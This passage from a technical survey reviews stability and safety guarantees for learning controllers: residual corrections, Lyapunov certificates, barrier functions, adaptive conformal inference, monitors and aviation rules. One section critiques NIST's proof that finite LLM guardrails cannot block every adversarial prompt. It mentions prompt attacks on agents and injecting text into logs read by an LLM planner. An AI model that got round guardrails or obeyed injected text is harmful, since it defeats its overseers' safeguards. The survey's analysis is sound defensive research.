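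*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues, 2026) leaves the trained controller unchanged and adds a small learned correction to its output. A gate limits the size of the correction, strengthens it when performance drops, and weakens any part that opposes the original controller's action.

The test ran 30 trials per condition on a simulated four-legged robot and measured how long the robot took to regain half of the reward it lost after a change.

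| Change | Original controller | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Mass 15% higher | 1,950 steps | 168 steps |
| Friction 2.1 times as high | not within 4,500 steps | 189 steps |
| Actuators at 76% strength | not within 4,500 steps | 3,962 steps |

With weakened actuators, two classical adaptive methods reached the halfway mark in fewer than 2,500 steps but performed worse over the whole recovery period. On two physical robots, the corrections shortened recovery by 19.5%.

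The limit on the correction holds throughout the change, but it guarantees stability only if the original controller can keep the changed plant stable by itself, so that the correction acts as one more bounded disturbance. Jayasinghe and colleagues assume this for a range of changes and describe it as an empirical regime, not a certified property. They also write that their main proposition about the gate is not a stability theorem. On the website at a = 2.3, where the original controller fails, an extra correction of at most 0.5 can reverse the growth only while the excess is below 1.67, and the excess passes that level at step 2. The gate can also slow recovery when a change has made the original controller too strong, because the useful correction then opposes that controller.

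**Certificates prepared in advance.** Cao, Shen and Quan (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, train a Lyapunov function V, a controller and an estimator of the change in V on many versions of a plant, such as drones with different masses, so that a few more training steps will adapt them to a new version. They also calculate how much change the starting point can tolerate without further training. If V falls at a rate of at least η·|x|² for the average plant, and the new version reduces that rate by at most c·|x|², V still falls as long as c is smaller than η.

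This guarantee holds during the change if the change is small enough and the learned estimates are right. For larger changes, Cao and colleagues rely on further training but do not prove that it will succeed or finish in time. In a simulated flight with 1.5 times the usual mass, their controller reached its target, while a controller trained on a single version diverged.

**Barriers with a probability bound.** *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) guarantees safety rather than stability, meaning that the robot keeps a minimum distance from obstacles. A neural network learns the forces missing from the robot's model, such as wind, and the program calculates an error bound from the network's recent errors. The controller makes the smallest change to the planned action that keeps the robot safe for every force within the bound. Each second, the controller acts 100 times, and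 the program updates the error bound 10 times and the network twice.

In simulations, a robot was given a path that led through an obstacle, while an unknown force alternately pushed it away from the obstacle and pulled it closer. The robot never came too close, whereas under the best-tuned version of an older adaptive method it was too close 42.5% of the time. Pan and colleagues aimed for a bound that would contain the true force 60% of the time, and across their online experiments it did so between 57% and 67% of the time. For roughly the first ten seconds, until enough data had arrived, the bound contained the force less often than the target.

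Flights with a 38-gram quadrotor in a wind of 7.6 m/s used a higher target of 90%. At 100 commands a second, a bound that fails for a tenth of them can fail ten times a second. A single failure need not cause a collision, but the 90% is not the probability of a safe flight. The bound in these tests also approximates the missing force from differences between successive measurements. A version without this approximation kept the simulated robot 2.6 metres from the obstacle on average, instead of 0.36 metres.

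*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026) comes closest to claiming the guarantee that an open world calls for. It presents theorems on safety and stability while a model reorganises itself after an abrupt change. The controller limits how far the model can move in one step and leaves wider safety margins when observations are surprising. But the proofs assume that the model's estimation error stays bounded throughout the adaptation, which is in doubt after an abrupt change. One theorem also requires the limit on the learning rate to shrink as surprise grows, although the paper describes the model as learning faster when surprise is high. The simulations show quick recovery, which is evidence for the method in those cases but not for the assumption in general.

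### Error rates and runs of errors

A different kind of guarantee requires no assumptions about the environment. It builds on conformal prediction, which turns any forecast into an interval. To get intervals that contain the outcome 90% of the time, a program records how far off past forecasts were and makes the next interval wide enough to have covered 90% of those errors. This works if past and future data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, but drift breaks that condition.

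Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the intervals by feedback. If α is the desired share of misses, the program uses a working value α_t in its place and updates it after each forecast:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ·(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. The two balance when one forecast in ten misses.

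Once α_t is below 0, the interval is infinite and the next forecast can't miss. In the same way, α_t can't keep rising above 1, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since α_t is just its starting value plus all the updates, the share of misses after T steps satisfies

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γ·T).

This holds even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on the volatility of 12 stocks. During the 2008 financial crisis, intervals without the correction missed the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae far too often, while the adaptive intervals' miss rate stayed close to the 10% target over two-year windows.

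With these settings, the right-hand side is 181/T. The bound is uninformative for the first 200 steps, allows a deviation of 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps, and falls to one percentage point after about 18,000.

For a feedback loop, the order of the misses matters more than their number. Suppose the website's excess halves whenever the load forecast is within its interval and grows by 30% whenever it isn't. Over 230 steps, a 10% miss rate means 23 misses. If they come every tenth step, the excess nearly disappears. If they come in a row, an excess of 1 passes 10 at the ninth miss and reaches 418 at the last. This can happen under the rule because it takes 23 consecutive misses to bring α_t from 0.1 to below 0. The run can be longer after a long period without misses. For example, 800 hits in a row raise α_t to 0.5, after which 112 consecutive misses are possible. The rule does limit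 the length of a run, but only to 224 misses with these settings.

A larger γ shortens the runs of misses. With γ = 0.1, the interval becomes infinite after two misses from the usual starting value. But then it stays infinite for about eight steps, during which it gives the controller no information about what to prepare for.

Delayed feedback can lengthen the runs of misses. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) analyses outcomes that arrive τ steps late by treating the forecasts as τ interleaved sequences, each with its own α_t. The long-run bound becomes about τ times as large. If new servers take twelve steps to show their effect, 276 misses can occur before the intervals in all twelve sequences become infinite.

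*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the data. Control researchers have nevertheless begun to use it, as in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026). *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (2026) points out that the standard rule controls how often violations happen but not how much they cost, and aims to control both. A limit on total cost would still allow violations to happen close together.

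*When World Models Lie* (2026) avoids infinite intervals by capping their width, and adds a safety fallback. With a cap, a hostile environment could cause a miss at every step, so the guarantee no longer holds without assumptions. The theorem requires each new run to be exchangeable with earlier calibration runs. It then limits the share of misses with a chosen probability, but again does not limit how many occur in a row.

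### Monitors and continuing evidence

A monitor can also track the learning process. Yerramalla, Fuller and colleagues (2003), in *Lyapunov Analysis of Neural Network Stability in an Adaptive Flight Control System*, studied a network that continued to learn in flight as part of a NASA research programme. They used a Lyapunov function for the learning process to show that the network settles when its data come from a fixed source. The source changes in flight, especially after damage, so they proposed monitoring the learning during operation to detect when it stops settling.

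This kind of monitor handles only detection, and only for the learner. It can't establish that the whole system is stable, because a network can converge to a poor model, and in Guo's example of fast-growing plants the estimate converges to the right answer while the state grows without limit. A monitor of the closed loop would also have to track a Lyapunov function of the plant's state. A rise in that function shows only that the old certificate no longer applies, and the system still needs a backup and enough time.

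The software engineering paper *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems*, by Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues, makes a broader proposal. It argues that both people and the system must keep supplying evidence about the system for as long as it exists. For example, people can prove properties and run simulations before deployment, while the running system checks its requirements against updated models. Ghezzi's online shop does a small part of this when it recalculates its failure probability from new data. The proposal describes how to organise the evidence, but an engineer still has to check that it arrives in time by comparing how fast it arrives with how fast the plant changes.

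*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) makes a similar case for agents that learn a model of their world. The usual practice is to train a controller and then verify it, which Delgrange calls unsatisfactory when goals and environments keep changing. Delgrange instead proposes running verification alongside learning to measure how well the model still matches the world. When the safety margin gets too small, the verifier would reject risky updates or have the agent collect more data.

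Delgrange gives the example of a delivery robot in a warehouse. The robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the model's data include no examples of the forklifts that drive there. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified because there is too little data about it. If a corridor is blocked, a language model could write a new model of the warehouse as a small program, which a model checker would test before the robot relies on it.

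One way to decide on updates is to keep every model consistent with the data and accept a new controller only if it improves on the current one under all of them. But this set, like an engineer's list of possible terms, may leave out the true environment. Delgrange also notes that existing versions of this approach need a lot of data and don't scale to general problems. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it is better evidence of gaps in current methods than of which methods work.

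### NIST's argument for continuous updating

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that it said supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* by NIST scientist Vassilev (2025), concerns guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden requests to a language model. It concludes that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

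The proof adapts an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. It assumes that prompts can have any length, that infinitely many are forbidden, and that a fixed checker accepts or rejects proofs. It uses the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a forbidden prompt. This statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer.

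A program could search through all the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x, and then output that x. The program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and a fixed amount of other code, so for large n it is much shorter than n bits. If it ever finished, a short program would have output a prompt that no short program can output. So the checker never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is often true.

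So the checker can't prove how long a program has to be to output a certain prompt. This doesn't imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, because the theorem also applies to a guardrail that blocks every prompt, which is useless but can't be evaded. Experiments give better support for the claim that adversarial prompts evade guardrails in practice. In some that Vassilev cites, prompt attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time.

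The theorem does not apply directly to stability, because it involves no plant, state or feedback over time. It shows that a checker misses some truths, but proving stability only requires showing that V falls for one particular loop. Infinitely many cases do not in themselves prevent a proof, since x² proves the website stable from all of its infinitely many starting points. Language models that plan adaptations are a partial exception. If an attacker can insert text into the logs that such a planner reads, prompts become one of the disturbances the loop has to withstand, though an engineer would still have to work out their effect on the plant.

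NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, continuously updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. This resembles the sequence of detection, updating and backup. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which applies equally to every updated set of guardrails because each set is still finite. Vassilev's practical argument is that defenders can make new attacks too expensive to find. That may work against people with limited budgets, but it doesn't apply to changes in the weather or in a drone's mass, which happen regardless of anyone's budget.

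### Aircraft that learn in service

Aviation regulators have so far mostly kept models from learning while an aircraft is in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models frozen before approval and excludes those that keep learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance treats learned AI, which is fixed before deployment, and learning AI, which changes during use, as separate assurance problems.

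A manufacturer can still collect data in service, retrain a model on the ground and seek approval for the new version, with as much computing time as verification requires. But during a flight, the aircraft has to handle any sudden change with the approved model and its backups, so the environment set and the backups have to be good enough from the start.

Freezing only part of a controller doesn't avoid this restriction. Jayasinghe and colleagues give certification as one reason for leaving a trained controller unchanged, but they add a correction that learns at every step in service, so a regulator would need evidence about the whole loop.
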